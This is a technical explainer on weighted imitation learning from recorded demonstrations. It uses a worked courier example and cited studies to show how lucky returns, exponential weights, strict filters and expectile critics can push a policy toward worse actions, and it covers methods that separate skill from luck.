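# Misleading quality signals in weighted imitation: lucky outcomes, critic errors and mislabeled rewards

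## Copying demonstrations in proportion to a score

Weighted imitation trains a computer program to act by having it copy recorded behaviour. Each recording has a score, such as the points a player won or the grade a human judge gave, and the program copies higher-scoring recordings more heavily. Engineers use the method to train robots on the movements of human operators and to train game-playing programs on archives of past matches. It can work entirely from old recordings, without trial and error, and the resulting program can act better than the average of the people or machines it copied. That gain depends on how reliably high scores mark good decisions. If they are unreliable, the program can copy poor decisions more often than it would without any scores.

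### States, actions and returns

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning about acting for reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the standard definitions. An agent, such as a robot or a delivery driver, is in some *state*, which consists of the facts about its situation that affect what happens next. It takes an *action*, receives a *reward* (a number) and enters a new state. Its *policy*, written π, is its rule for choosing actions, and π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. The *return*, R, is the total reward the agent actually receives from a given step to the end of one run. Many methods discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86.

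A return partly reflects chance. The *quality* of an action in a given state, Q, is its true return averaged over the chance events that could follow. Quality also depends on how the agent acts afterwards. For recorded data, the natural choice is to assume that it follows the *behaviour policy*, π₀, the rule or mixture of rules that produced the recordings. An action's *advantage* is its quality minus the average quality of the actions the policy takes in that state, so a positive advantage means the action is better than the policy's average. Nobody can observe quality directly, but engineers can train a *critic*, a model that estimates the quality of actions or states from data.

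### Plain cloning

A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of states and actions, by a person or a machine. The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which treats the problem as ordinary classification: the state is the input and the recorded action is the correct label. Training adjusts the policy to minimise

L(π) = −Σ log π(a|s),

where the sum runs over all recorded pairs of state and action. Each term is small when the policy gives a high probability to what the demonstrator did, and it grows without limit as that probability falls to zero. In a state that occurs many times in the data, the minimum lies at the recorded frequencies. If drivers turned left in 80 of 100 recordings, the cloned policy turns left with probability 0.8. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the clone reproduces π₀.

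Cloning also reproduces the faults of π₀ because, as Wang, Xiong and colleagues observe in *Exponentially Weighted Imitation Learning for Batched Historical Data*, it does not distinguish between good and bad actions. How much this harms performance depends on the data. In *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets*, Grigsby and Qi (2021) built nine datasets for each of five simulated control tasks, ranging from near-expert recordings to sets in which poor samples outnumbered expert ones by almost 65 to 1. Plain clones' performance fell sharply as the poor samples accumulated.

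### The weighted loss

Weighted imitation changes one thing in the formula. Each recorded action has a *score*, and a function w turns the score into a weight:

L(π) = −Σ w(score) log π(a|s).

If w equals 1 for every record, weighted imitation is the same as plain cloning. Doubling a record's weight has the same effect as adding a second copy of it to the data. *Dataset Distillation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes an equivalent procedure, in which the training program draws each record with a probability proportional to its weight.

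The policy that minimises the weighted loss has a simple form. Setting the derivative to zero for each action in a state, while the probabilities sum to one, gives

π(a|s) ∝ π₀(a|s) × (average weight of the records of a in s).

Suppose a state has 80 records of one action and 20 of another, and the rarer action has four times the average weight. Multiplying each action's count by its average weight gives the same number, so the learned policy picks each action half the time. The formula gives no probability to an action with no records, however good it might be. Because the formula averages the weights rather than the scores, luck can influence the result even when it cancels out of the average score.

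Three choices of w account for most of the methods in use.

The first is the *top-percentile filter*, which gives a weight of 1 to the best-scoring fraction of the data and 0 to the rest. *Decision Transformer* (2021) introduced a version called percentile behavioural cloning, which ranks the recorded time steps by the return of the run they belong to and clones the top X per cent. The paper tested values of X from 10 to 100. It used the method to understand a different algorithm and did not consider it realistic, because the only way to find the best X is to try out the resulting policies.

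Exponential weights, w = exp(score/T), keep all the data but favour high scores smoothly. T is the *temperature*. If two records differ by 10 points, the better one weighs about 1.1 times as much at T = 100, 2.7 times as much at T = 10 and 148 times as much at T = 2. A very high temperature brings back plain cloning, and a very low one leaves almost nothing but the top scorers. (Papers write T as β or λ, and some use β for its inverse, so that a large β means a low temperature.)

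*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) derives the exponential by finding the policy with the greatest expected advantage over the data, subject to a limit on its Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) from π₀. The solution is π₀(a|s) exp(A(s,a)/T), rescaled to sum to one, where A is the advantage and T is the multiplier that enforces the limit. The derivation uses the true advantage, but training uses an estimate, so the argument for the exponential holds only to the extent that the estimate is accurate.

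The remaining option is to keep a record if its estimated advantage is positive and drop it otherwise, which leaves no temperature to tune. Grigsby and Qi tested nine variants of the exponential weight on three simulated walking and running tasks and found little correlation between a variant's rank on one task and its rank on the others. One variant ranked first on the two-legged walker, with a return of 4,509, but last on the one-legged hopper, with a return of 26 compared with 3,622 for the best variant. Grigsby and Qi used the positive-advantage rule for the rest of their experiments.

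### Where the scores come from

MARWIL, the method of Wang, Xiong and colleagues, weights each recorded action by the exponential of the difference between the observed return of that single run and a learned estimate of the normal return for that state. The team used it to train a player of the mobile game King of Glory from millions of human replays. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR), from Peng and colleagues, has the same form but caps very large weights. Its standard version also blends observed rewards with predicted ones to make the return estimate less variable.

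*AWAC* (Nair, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) keeps the exponential weight but uses a critic to estimate the advantage. The critic is trained by "bootstrapping", which means fitting its estimate for one step to the reward received plus its own estimate for the next step. *Critic Regularized Regression* (CRR; Wang, Novikov and colleagues, 2020), developed at about the same time, also uses a critic and offers both the exponential weight and the positive-advantage rule. In both methods the critic evaluates the policy being trained rather than π₀, so the standard an action has to beat can shift during training.

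In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) train a policy to imitate only the runs that achieved the task. They call this filtered behavioural cloning.

The robotics dataset robomimic labels its human operators Better, Okay or Worse according to their experience, and a team can train only on the Better operators' demonstrations.

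Newer robotics work often bases the score on an estimate of progress. In *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026), a learned model predicts how far along the task is, and each short stretch of movement gets a weight between 0 and 1 based on how much the prediction rises. *χ0* (2026) uses elapsed time to indicate progress and describes this as a heuristic that assumes a task only moves forward.

Engineers accept this dependence on scores because the gains can be large. Omori and colleagues compared plain cloning with cloning only the top 10 per cent of runs by return on a set of simulated locomotion tasks, and the average normalised score rose from 38.7 to 78.2. On two robot-arm tasks with success labels, average success rose from 45 to 89 per cent. Most of the benefit on the locomotion tasks came from datasets that mixed good and bad runs. On one dataset of more uniform quality, filtering scored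 slightly lower than plain cloning (61.1 against 64.4), a difference well within the noise. Wang, Xiong and colleagues mixed ten matches by a competent driving program with ten matches of random steering in a racing simulator. Plain cloning earned 2,710 points per episode, and the strongest weighting they tried earned 9,492. The good and bad data in that experiment differed about as much as they could, so it shows what weighting can do when the two are easy to tell apart.

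### Quality and error

The score is a stand-in for quality, and the difference between the two needs a name:

score = quality + error.

The error in an observed return is *luck*, the part of the return due to chance events after the action, while the error in a critic's score is the critic's estimation error. Other errors arise when the reward measures the wrong thing, or when a human rater judges a decision by its result. If the score is an estimated advantage, the same average is subtracted from the quality of every action in a state, so the ranking of the actions does not change. A success label also fits the equation if success is what the designers want. The label is then a return of 1 or 0, and an action's quality is its probability of success.

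Many scores apply to a whole run, but the learner copies individual actions. If a robot fumbles its first grasp, then recovers and finishes the task, a success label gives the fumble full weight. To address this problem, *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (2026) assigns a separate weight to each short segment of a run.

Human ratings raise a different difficulty, because somebody has to decide which quality they should measure. In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained separate plain clones on robomimic's Better and Worse operators to place a square nut on a rod. With 100 demonstrations each and the usual 25-second limit, the clones of Better operators succeeded 55 per cent of the time and the clones of Worse operators 35 per cent. With 100 seconds allowed, the figures were 57 and 52 per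 cent, so the label mostly reflected speed on this task. A team that can wait longer for the nut to be placed would lose useful data by giving the Worse operators a weight of zero. When the task was to move a can between bins, however, most of the gap remained at 100 seconds. The nut result also does not justify pooling all the data, because half-and-half mixtures on that task did worse than expected from the two groups' separate values.

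These errors do not affect plain cloning, because its loss does not use the scores. In weighted imitation, the scores help set the target that the policy fits. A policy can fit a wrong target perfectly, so a low training loss does not rule out these errors. More data of the same kind may not help either, because it brings each action's average weight closer to a long-run value that still includes the effect of the error.

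The scores can also exclude most of a dataset. Grigsby and Qi found that their critics typically gave a negative advantage to more than half of the data, and in some cases to as much as 90 per cent, so under the positive-advantage rule the learner copied only the small remainder. Many of the estimates were so close to zero that randomness in the estimator could determine whether a record was kept.

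### The couriers

We can calculate the effect of an error exactly in a small example. A firm's couriers all make the same delivery, and the firm awards points for each delivery. Half of the couriers take a motorway, which always earns 60 points. The other half take a shortcut, which earns 100 points with probability 0.3 and 20 points with probability 0.7, depending on the traffic. The shortcut's average is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44 points.

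| Route | Share of records | Return | Quality | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0.5 | 60 | 60 | +8 |
| Shortcut | 0.5 | 100 (probability 0.3) or 20 (probability 0.7) | 44 | −8 |

The example has one state (the start of the delivery) and two actions, and the points measure exactly what the firm wants, so luck is the only possible error in an observed return. Luck is always zero on the motorway. On the shortcut it is +56 on a good day and −24 on a bad one, and it averages zero. In 1,000 recorded deliveries the firm can expect about 150 with 100 points, 500 with 60 and 350 with 20, and all the 100-point deliveries will have used the shortcut, which is the worse route.

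Plain cloning copies the couriers and takes each route half the time, for an average of 52 points. The best policy always takes the motorway and averages 60. A policy that takes the motorway with probability p averages 44 + 16p. Weighting the records therefore helps the firm only if it raises p above one half, and harms the firm if it lowers p below that.

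## Why lucky outcomes attract too much weight

Whether weighting helps the courier firm depends on how much weight the function assigns to the shortcut's occasional 100 points. A single formula determines this for any weight function and shows that some common choices favour the worse route, however many deliveries the firm records.

### The policy that unlimited data produce

The learned policy multiplies each action's recorded frequency by the average weight of its records. Suppose the weight is f(R), a function of the observed return. As records accumulate, an action's average weight settles at its expected value, and the policy settles at

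π(a|s) = π₀(a|s) × E[f(R)|s,a] / Z(s).

Here E[f(R)|s,a] is the average of f(R) over the returns that could follow action a in state s, and Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. The result assumes that the average weight is finite and that the model can represent any set of probabilities. An action becomes more common than in the data if its expected weight is above the average for its state, and less common if below.

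The learner applies f to each return and then averages the results. To favour actions by quality, it would have to average the returns first, which gives the quality, and then apply f. The two orders give the same result for every possible pattern of luck only if f is a straight line. More data cannot remove the difference, because the formula already describes the case of unlimited data.

### Linear weights

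If f(R) = R and all returns are positive, an action's expected weight equals its quality. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) derives the resulting policy, π₀(a|s)Q(s,a)/V(s), where V(s) is the average quality of the recorded actions in the state. The paper proves that this policy never does worse than π₀ and does strictly better in any state where the recorded actions differ in quality.

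For a single decision, the gain equals the variance of quality across the recorded actions divided by V. The quality of each of the couriers' routes differs from the average of 52 by 8 points, so the variance is 64 and the gain is 64/52, or about 1.2 points. This raises the firm's average to about 53.2. The shortcut's luck has no effect, because its good and bad days cancel in the average.

The gain is small because the two average weights, 60 and 44, are similar. The gain also depends on where the points scale starts. If the firm subtracted 20 from every score, the average weights would be 40 and 24, and the learned policy would average 54.0 points on the original scale. If the firm added 1,000 to every score, the result would be almost the same as with plain cloning. Linear weights also need a known lower limit on the return, since a negative weight would train the policy away from an action.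 Exponential weights avoid both problems because they are always positive and adding a constant to every return leaves the policy unchanged.

Success labels are a special case because the return can only be 0 or 1. Any function of the return then matches a straight line through two points, so its expected value depends only on the probability of success. This is why copying successes has guarantees that other kinds of weighting lack.

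### The bonus for variance

A convex function, such as an exponential, curves upwards. It gains more from a return above the average than it loses from one equally far below, so of two actions with the same quality, the one with more variable returns receives more weight. If an action's returns follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean Q and variance σ², the expected exponential weight is

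E[exp(R/T)] = exp(Q/T + σ²/(2T²)).

This is the weight that a predictable action would receive if its quality were Q + σ²/(2T). The second term is a bonus for variance, in the same units as the return. A more variable action gets a higher weight than a better one when its extra variance, divided by 2T, exceeds the gap in quality. At a temperature of T = 10, an action whose returns have a standard deviation of 20 points gets a bonus of 400/20 = 20 points over a predictable one. Halving the temperature or doubling the variance doubles the bonus.

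This can happen even when returns are not Gaussian. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022) expand the same exponential average as a series whose first two terms are the mean and β/2 times the variance, where β corresponds to 1/T. They call a positive β risk-seeking and a negative one risk-averse. A designer who uses their criterion chooses the sign deliberately, but in weighted imitation it is always positive because the weights are meant to favour high scores.

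Researchers who treat control as a problem of statistical inference reached the same result in a different way. They suppose that each step is "optimal" with a probability that grows exponentially with its reward, then work out which actions were likely if every step was optimal. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, shows that when chance affects the next state, one very good possible outcome can dominate an action's estimated value even if terrible outcomes are much more likely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the error to an implicit assumption that the agent can influence chance events. The calculation starts from a good result, so it treats the favourable event as part of the plan.

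### What the couriers learn

The table applies several weightings to the couriers' records, with unlimited data.

| Weighting | Share taking the motorway | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain cloning) | 50% | 52.0 |
| Linear | 58% | 53.2 |
| Exponential, T = 100 | 52% | 52.3 |
| Exponential, T = 20 | 30% | 48.8 |
| Exponential, T = 10 | 6% | 44.9 |
| Top 65% of returns | 77% | 56.3 |
| Top 15% of returns | 0% | 44.0 |

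At T = 20, every motorway delivery has a weight of exp(60/20), or about 20.1. A lucky shortcut has a weight of about 148.4 and an unlucky one about 2.7, so the shortcut's average weight is 0.3 × 148.4 + 0.7 × 2.7 ≈ 46.4. Although seven in ten shortcuts go badly, the lucky ones have such large weights that the learned policy takes the worse route 70 per cent of the time and averages 3.2 points less than plain cloning. If the firm had put each route's true quality in the exponent, the same temperature would have produced a policy that averages 55.0 points, 3 more than plain cloning.

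The two routes have equal average weights at T ≈ 47. Below that temperature, exponential weighting does worse than plain cloning. The Gaussian rule roughly predicts this point from the shortcut's return variance of 1,344 and its quality deficit of 16 points, giving 1,344/(2 × 16) = 42. The true figure is higher because the shortcut's returns are skewed, with rare large gains and frequent smaller losses. Higher temperatures help little, and even the best one, T ≈ 94, earns only about 52.3.

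Štrupl and colleagues give an even simpler example of this reversal. One action always returns 1, and another returns 2 with probability one third and 0 otherwise, so their expected returns are 1 and 2/3. If the weight is 3 to the power of the return (a temperature of about 0.9), the expected weights are 3 and 11/3, so the worse action gets more weight. The example refutes an earlier claim by Peters and Schaal that a positive, increasing transformation of the reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

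### Why a baseline does not remove the effect

The baseline that MARWIL and AWR subtract, an estimate of the state's normal return, looks like a correction for luck. Within a state, however, it changes nothing:

exp((R − V(s))/T) = exp(R/T) × exp(−V(s)/T).

The last factor is the same for every record in the state, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. If the firm subtracts its average of 52 points from every return, the couriers' policy at T = 20 still takes the shortcut 70 per cent of the time.

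The baseline prevents states with high returns from dominating the training of a model that cannot fit every state perfectly, and Peng and colleagues found it crucial to AWR's performance. But it adjusts for how good the situation was before the action, so it doesn't correct for luck that comes afterwards. AWR's cap on large weights does reduce the effect of luck, although Peng and colleagues introduced it to keep training stable. With the baseline subtracted and a cap of 5, the couriers' policy would take the shortcut 52 per cent of the time, which is much better than 70 per cent but still slightly worse than plain cloning.

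### Thresholds

Under a top-percentile filter, an action's expected weight is the probability that its return exceeds the threshold. The distance between the return and the threshold does not affect the weight.

The filter's effect on the couriers therefore depends almost entirely on the threshold. With a threshold between 20 and 60, every motorway delivery passes but only 30 per cent of shortcuts do. These deliveries make up the top 65 per cent of the data, and training on them produces the best policy in the table. With a threshold between 60 and 100, only the lucky shortcuts, the top 15 per cent, pass. A policy trained on them always takes the shortcut and averages 44 points, although every delivery it copied earned 100.

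Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, finds the same pattern in a larger example. A learner chooses among 100 options, each with a random payoff between 0 and 1. One option averages 0.9 and rarely strays far from it. The other 99 average 0.5, with most of their payoffs near 0 or 1. Imitating only choices whose payoffs exceed a moderately high threshold improves the policy more than weighting choices by payoff, because the good option usually passes and the others usually fail. The good option exceeds 0.8 about 92 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for a typical volatile option. A very high threshold makes the policy worse than the original, because the volatile options pass more often. A typical one exceeds 0.99 about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 per cent for the good option.

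This makes it hard to judge a strict filter from the data it keeps. The retained runs all have excellent returns because the filter selected them for that, and skill can't be distinguished from luck using those returns alone. Russo writes that a policy that imitates the actions in successful runs "cannot re-create the luck".

### Requesting a high return

Much of the evidence about luck comes from a closely related method, return conditioning. Engineers train a policy to predict the recorded action from the state and the return that followed, then give it a high target return when they use it. Decision Transformer works this way. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) shows that with unlimited data, the policy for a target return g is proportional to π₀(a|s) times the probability that action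 a leads to a return of exactly g. This is the general formula with f equal to 1 when the return is g and 0 otherwise.

A rare lucky outcome can lead a policy to choose a much worse action. In one example, the data contain two actions equally often. The first always gives a reward of 1 − ε, for a small ε, and the second gives 1 with probability ε and otherwise 0. If ε is 0.01, the first averages 0.99 and the second 0.01. Only the second ever gives exactly 1, so a policy with a target of 1 always chooses it. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar case in which one action always gives 10 and another gives 100 with probability 0.01. A policy with a target of 100 chooses the second action and averages 1.

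Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. Suppose that at each step the outcome departs from its usual course with probability at most ε, that a run has H steps, and that the target return occurs in at least a fraction α of runs. The policy's average return then falls short of the target by at most ε(1/α + 2)H². The important quantity is ε/α, the amount of chance relative to how common the target is. If the target occurs in only one run in a thousand, the bound is weak even when outcomes depart from their usual course only once in a thousand steps. They reach essentially the same result for top-percentile filters.

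### The gambling task

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested return conditioning on tasks they designed to involve chance. The simplest has three actions, which the data contain equally often. One always pays 1. The other two are gambles that lose on average, though one of them sometimes pays 1 as well. Of the records with a return of exactly 1, two thirds come from the safe action and one third from this gamble, which averages −2.5. A policy with a target of 1 copies those proportions and earns

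2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17.

The safe action would have delivered exactly the requested return every time. The experimental results were consistent with the calculation. After training on 100,000 recorded steps, Decision Transformer's best result with any target was −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.24 across three training runs.

The example shows a failure to find the best action, which is a weaker result than the couriers' reversal. The paper reports that average returns from −5 to 1 are attainable, which implies that the remaining gamble averages −5. Plain cloning would then earn about −2.2, so conditioning on a return of 1 still does considerably better than cloning.

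### Which targets a policy can reach

Paster and colleagues also prove a general result about targets. They call a target *consistently achievable* if the policy conditioned on it reaches it every time. They assume unlimited data and a policy that takes the whole history of the run into account. A target that occurs in the data is then consistently achievable if and only if, at every step,

p(next state | history) = p(next state | history, target reached),

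where the history includes the action just taken. In other words, learning that a run reached the target must reveal nothing about how chance events turned out.

If the condition holds, chance events are distributed the same way in the runs that reached the target as they are in general. The policy copies the actions from those runs, so it reproduces the runs and always reaches the target. Conversely, if the policy always reaches the target, knowing that it did so adds no information about chance events, so the condition holds. An earlier draft of the paper claimed the result for policies that see only the current state. Yang and colleagues found a counterexample, and Paster and colleagues corrected the theorem.

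For the couriers, 60 points is a consistently achievable target. Only the motorway ever earns 60, so a policy with that target always takes the motorway. A target of 100 is not consistently achievable, because couriers earn 100 only when traffic is light. An engineer who requested the highest return in the data would therefore choose the wrong target.

The theorem shows when a policy will achieve exactly the return requested, but it does not show that every other use of returns makes a policy worse, since a policy can miss the requested return and still be good. For example, linear weights improve the couriers' average even though the return they use depends on the traffic.

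### Connect Four and 2048

Paster and colleagues' other two tasks are games. In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except that it fails to block the rightmost column 20 per cent of the time. Half of the recorded games come from a nearly perfect player, who can always force a win by moving first. The other half come from a player who puts every piece in the rightmost column and relies on the opponent failing to block it. The learner's data includes wins by both players, and the result alone doesn't show which wins needed luck.

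The paper gives conflicting results for this game. Its main table lists an average return of 0.80 for Decision Transformer, on a scale where a win counts 1 and a loss −1. According to the text, however, the return-conditioned policy could not exceed 0.2, which corresponds to winning 60 per cent of games, and a version with a simpler neural network scored 0.24. The lower figures agree with each other and are well below the 0.61 of Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which estimates the values of actions with a deliberately cautious critic. If 0.80 is correct, return conditioning did better than CQL.

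The results are clearer for 2048, a puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. In the simplified version, the player wins by making a 128 tile, and the data mix random play with play by a trained program. Decision Transformer won 57 per cent of its games and CQL won 70 per cent. Training on all 5 million steps instead of 5 per cent of them did not improve the return-conditioned policy. This matches the formula, because the error it describes does not come from a shortage of data.

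In both games the return is close to a success label, so theory predicts no variance bonus. The policies fall short because lucky wins by weak players remain among the examples. Paster and colleagues do not report results for plain cloning on these tasks, so it is unclear whether conditioning ever did worse than ignoring the scores. Conditioning on average returns, from which they try to remove the effect of chance, did better on all three tasks.

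### Why standard benchmarks rarely show the problem

Filtering by return works well in published tests, perhaps because they involve little luck. Omori and colleagues roughly doubled the average score on simulated locomotion tasks by cloning only the top 10 per cent of runs. Paster and colleagues point out that most benchmarks for learning from recorded data, including simulated locomotion and Atari games, are deterministic or nearly so, meaning the same action in the same state has almost the same result every time. Brandfonbrener and colleagues likewise note that none of the tasks they used from D4RL, a widely used benchmark collection, has random dynamics.

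Returns still vary in a deterministic task because the recorded agents make different choices later in the run, which the learner can also copy. Suppose the shortcut's result depended on a junction instead of the traffic, with 30 per cent of couriers turning left and earning 100 points, and 70 per cent turning right and earning 20. The returns in the data would be the same as before. The top 15 per cent would again contain only shortcuts, but all of them would include the left turn. A policy trained on them would earn 100 points every time, so the filter that gave the worst result with traffic would now give the best possible one.

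The same reasoning applies to exponential weights. If the environment is deterministic and the recordings come from a single policy, the learned policy reproduces each recorded run in proportion to its weight. High-return runs become more common, so the average return cannot fall.

The benchmark results are therefore good evidence about tasks in which actions have predictable effects, but they provide little evidence about driving in traffic, holding a conversation or playing against an unpredictable opponent. Newer tests cover some of this gap. According to *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026), the standard D4RL tasks had become so easy by 2024 that they no longer separated methods, and a more recent collection, OGBench, includes randomness among its challenges. Theory has changed more slowly. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026), which evaluates its method on OGBench, follows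 earlier work in assuming deterministic dynamics for its main derivation. It acknowledges that its way of fitting values, which gives more influence to better-than-expected outcomes, produces overestimates when the dynamics are random.

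## Separating luck from choice

The courier firm can correct for traffic by replacing each delivery's return with the average return for its route before computing the weights. Every shortcut delivery then scores 44 and every motorway delivery scores 60, so with exponential weights at T = 20 the learned policy averages 55.0 points instead of 48.8.

Several methods apply the same principle to harder problems by replacing the outcome of one run with an average over the possible outcomes. This brings the score closer to the real objective, and Russo traces the failures of return conditioning to a mismatch between the score and the objective. But it can be hard to find outcomes to average. The firm has 1,000 records of the same decision, but a robot's cameras hardly ever record the same state twice, so engineers need a model to identify which states or runs are similar enough to compare.

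### Dividing a return into skill and luck

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, show that any return divides exactly into three parts. Without discounting,

return = value of the starting state + advantages of the actions + effects of chance.

The effect of chance at each step is the value of the state that followed minus the average value of the states that could have followed. Adding this to the action's advantage gives the reward plus the change in value from one state to the next. When these totals are summed over a whole run, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the return minus the value of the starting state.

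The sum is 100 = 52 − 8 + 56 for a lucky shortcut and 20 = 52 − 8 − 24 for an unlucky one, and the action contributes −8 in both cases.

Pan and Schölkopf estimate the parts by training three functions whose sum must match the observed returns. The advantages must average to zero over the policy's actions, and the effects of chance must average to zero over the possible next states. The second condition requires knowing the probability of each next state, so they also train a model of the environment. They tested the method on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games. Including the chance term made little difference in the deterministic games and improved performance in the games with randomness. The agents collected new data throughout, so the experiment does not show how much the method would improve weighted imitation of fixed recordings.

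### Lucky starting states

Some luck comes before the first action. Suppose half of the couriers start from a depot that adds 40 points to their return whatever they do. If the firm weights every step of a run by the exponential of the whole run's return divided by 20, these couriers' actions count exp(40/20) ≈ 7.4 times as much as the other couriers' at every junction both groups pass.

*Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting* (Hong, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) corrects for lucky starting states by subtracting the starting state's estimated value from the return. The estimate comes from a linear regression of returns on starting states, so the correction takes very little computation. Unlike MARWIL's baseline, this subtraction can change the policy within a state, because runs with different starting states can later pass through the same state.

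Hong and colleagues tested weighting by return on simulated locomotion data that mixed a few good runs with many poor ones. It clearly beat uniform sampling, with or without the correction. The correction made no visible difference, probably because the runs all started in similar positions.

It also does not remove the effect of later luck. Hong and colleagues give an example in which a strict filter keeps only the winning outcomes of a gamble that is worse than the safe option.

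Weighting still beat uniform sampling in three simple control tasks where a random action replaced the agent's choice 10 per cent of the time. This is a mild test, since the same noise affects every choice and probably doesn't make one action much riskier than another.

### Grouping runs by behaviour

ESPER is the method that Paster and colleagues developed for conditioning on average returns. It has three stages:

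1. A neural network assigns each run to a cluster. Training rewards it when the cluster helps a second network predict the agent's actions, and penalises it when the cluster helps a third network predict the next state.
2. Another network estimates the average return of each cluster.
3. A policy learns to predict the recorded action from the state and this average. In use, the engineer requests a high average return.

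The penalty in the first stage keeps information about chance out of the clusters. It discourages a cluster of "shortcuts on good days", which would reveal the traffic. Clusters of "shortcuts" and "motorway deliveries" reveal only the courier's choice. Their averages are 44 and 60, so a policy with a target of 60 takes the motorway. The reward for predicting actions is also necessary, because without it, putting every run in one useless cluster would satisfy the penalty.

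ESPER and CQL, the cautious critic-based method, both earned the maximum of 1.0 on the gambling task. ESPER scored 0.99 in Connect Four against CQL's 0.61, and won 81 per cent of games in 2048 against CQL's 70 per cent. The lead in 2048 is less certain because each method had only three training runs, and the standard deviations were 6 and 9 percentage points. ESPER's figures are its best results over a range of target returns, and an engineer could find the best target only by testing the policies. This may matter less for ESPER than for ordinary return conditioning, because ESPER's actual returns were usually close to the target.

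Paster and colleagues also trained several versions of ESPER with different settings on the gambling task. The versions whose clusters helped to predict chance events performed worse, which supports the explanation.

ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of how the environment changes, which may be hard to train in complicated settings. Training its networks against each other is also sensitive to hyperparameters such as the learning rate. The same data can support many different clusterings, so results may vary between training runs.

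### Limiting what the policy knows about the future

ESPER describes a cluster to the policy only by its average return, so the policy may mix very different behaviours that have the same average. ESPER's independence condition covers next states but not random rewards.

Yang and colleagues address both problems in Dichotomy of Control (DoC). Their policy receives z, a learned summary of the rest of the run, instead of a return. Training requires z to have zero *mutual information* with the next reward and the next state, given the history and the current action. Mutual information measures how much can be learned about one variable from another, so z can contain information about the agent's later choices but not about how chance events turn out. When the policy runs, the program samples many values of z, estimates the average return for each, and gives the policy the value with the highest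 estimate.

Yang and colleagues prove that this estimate equals the policy's true average return if training is perfect and outcomes occur as often in the data as in the environment.

The simplest test of DoC has two options. In one version, the better option gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 but makes up only 10 per cent of the records. The worse option gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and makes up the other 90 per cent. Both options therefore supply the same number of rewarded records, so a policy that copies only those records chooses each option half the time and averages 0.5. That is better than the 0.18 average from cloning all the records, but always choosing the better option would average 0.9. DoC came close to 0.9 with 1,000 records.

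In FrozenLake, a small grid on which the agent often slips sideways, DoC's advantage over Decision Transformer depended on how many of the recorded actions were random. At 30 per cent, the two methods performed similarly. At 70 per cent, Decision Transformer did little better than plain cloning, while DoC still learned reasonable policies. However, DoC struggles to join good parts of different runs, which is a strength of methods that use a critic.

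### How luck enters a critic

A critic trained with ordinary squared error averages over chance automatically, because the mean is the number that minimises squared error. But many designers want the critic to reflect the best recorded actions instead of the average ones, so they fit an upper *expectile*. The expectile of a set of outcomes x at level τ is the number m that minimises the average of

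|τ − 1(x < m)| × (x − m)²,

where 1(x < m) equals 1 if x is below m and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5 this is the mean, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches the maximum. At τ = 0.9, an outcome above m counts nine times as heavily as one equally far below.

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, first consider a single loss. With L_τ for the expectile loss, γ for the discount factor, and s′ and a′ for the next recorded state and action, it is

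L(Q) = E[L_τ(r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a))].

The target r + γQ(s′,a′) can be high because the demonstrator chose a good next action or because chance led to a good next state. The loss favours high targets in both cases, so a lucky transition raises the estimated quality of the action before it.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids this with two separate losses:

L(V) = E[L_τ(Q(s,a) − V(s))]

L(Q) = E[(r + γV(s′) − Q(s,a))²].

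IQL fits V to an expectile over the recorded actions in the same state. It fits Q with squared error, which averages over the next states. It then trains its policy by weighted imitation, with weights of exp((Q − V)/T).

For the couriers, we can treat the traffic as the next state, worth 100 points if light and 20 if heavy, and set τ to 0.9 with no discounting. Under the single loss, the shortcut's value m satisfies

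0.9 × 0.3 × (100 − m) = 0.1 × 0.7 × (m − 20),

so m ≈ 83.5. The motorway's value is still 60. At T = 20, the policy takes the shortcut 76 per cent of the time and averages 47.8 points, which is worse than plain cloning. Any τ above 0.7 ranks the shortcut first. With IQL's two losses, the estimated qualities are 44 and 60, so the policy averages 55.0 points, the same as with the firm's route averages.

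The single loss is still used where chance plays little part. *Value Improved Actor Critic Algorithms* (2024) uses it in deterministic environments and warns that it can make a critic risk-seeking in random ones. Omura, Ota and colleagues (2025) use it in *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* for agents that collect new data, and lower τ from near 1 to 0.5 during training. They chose this schedule to reduce a different kind of overestimation, but it should also remove the preference for lucky transitions by the end of training, when the loss is ordinary squared error.

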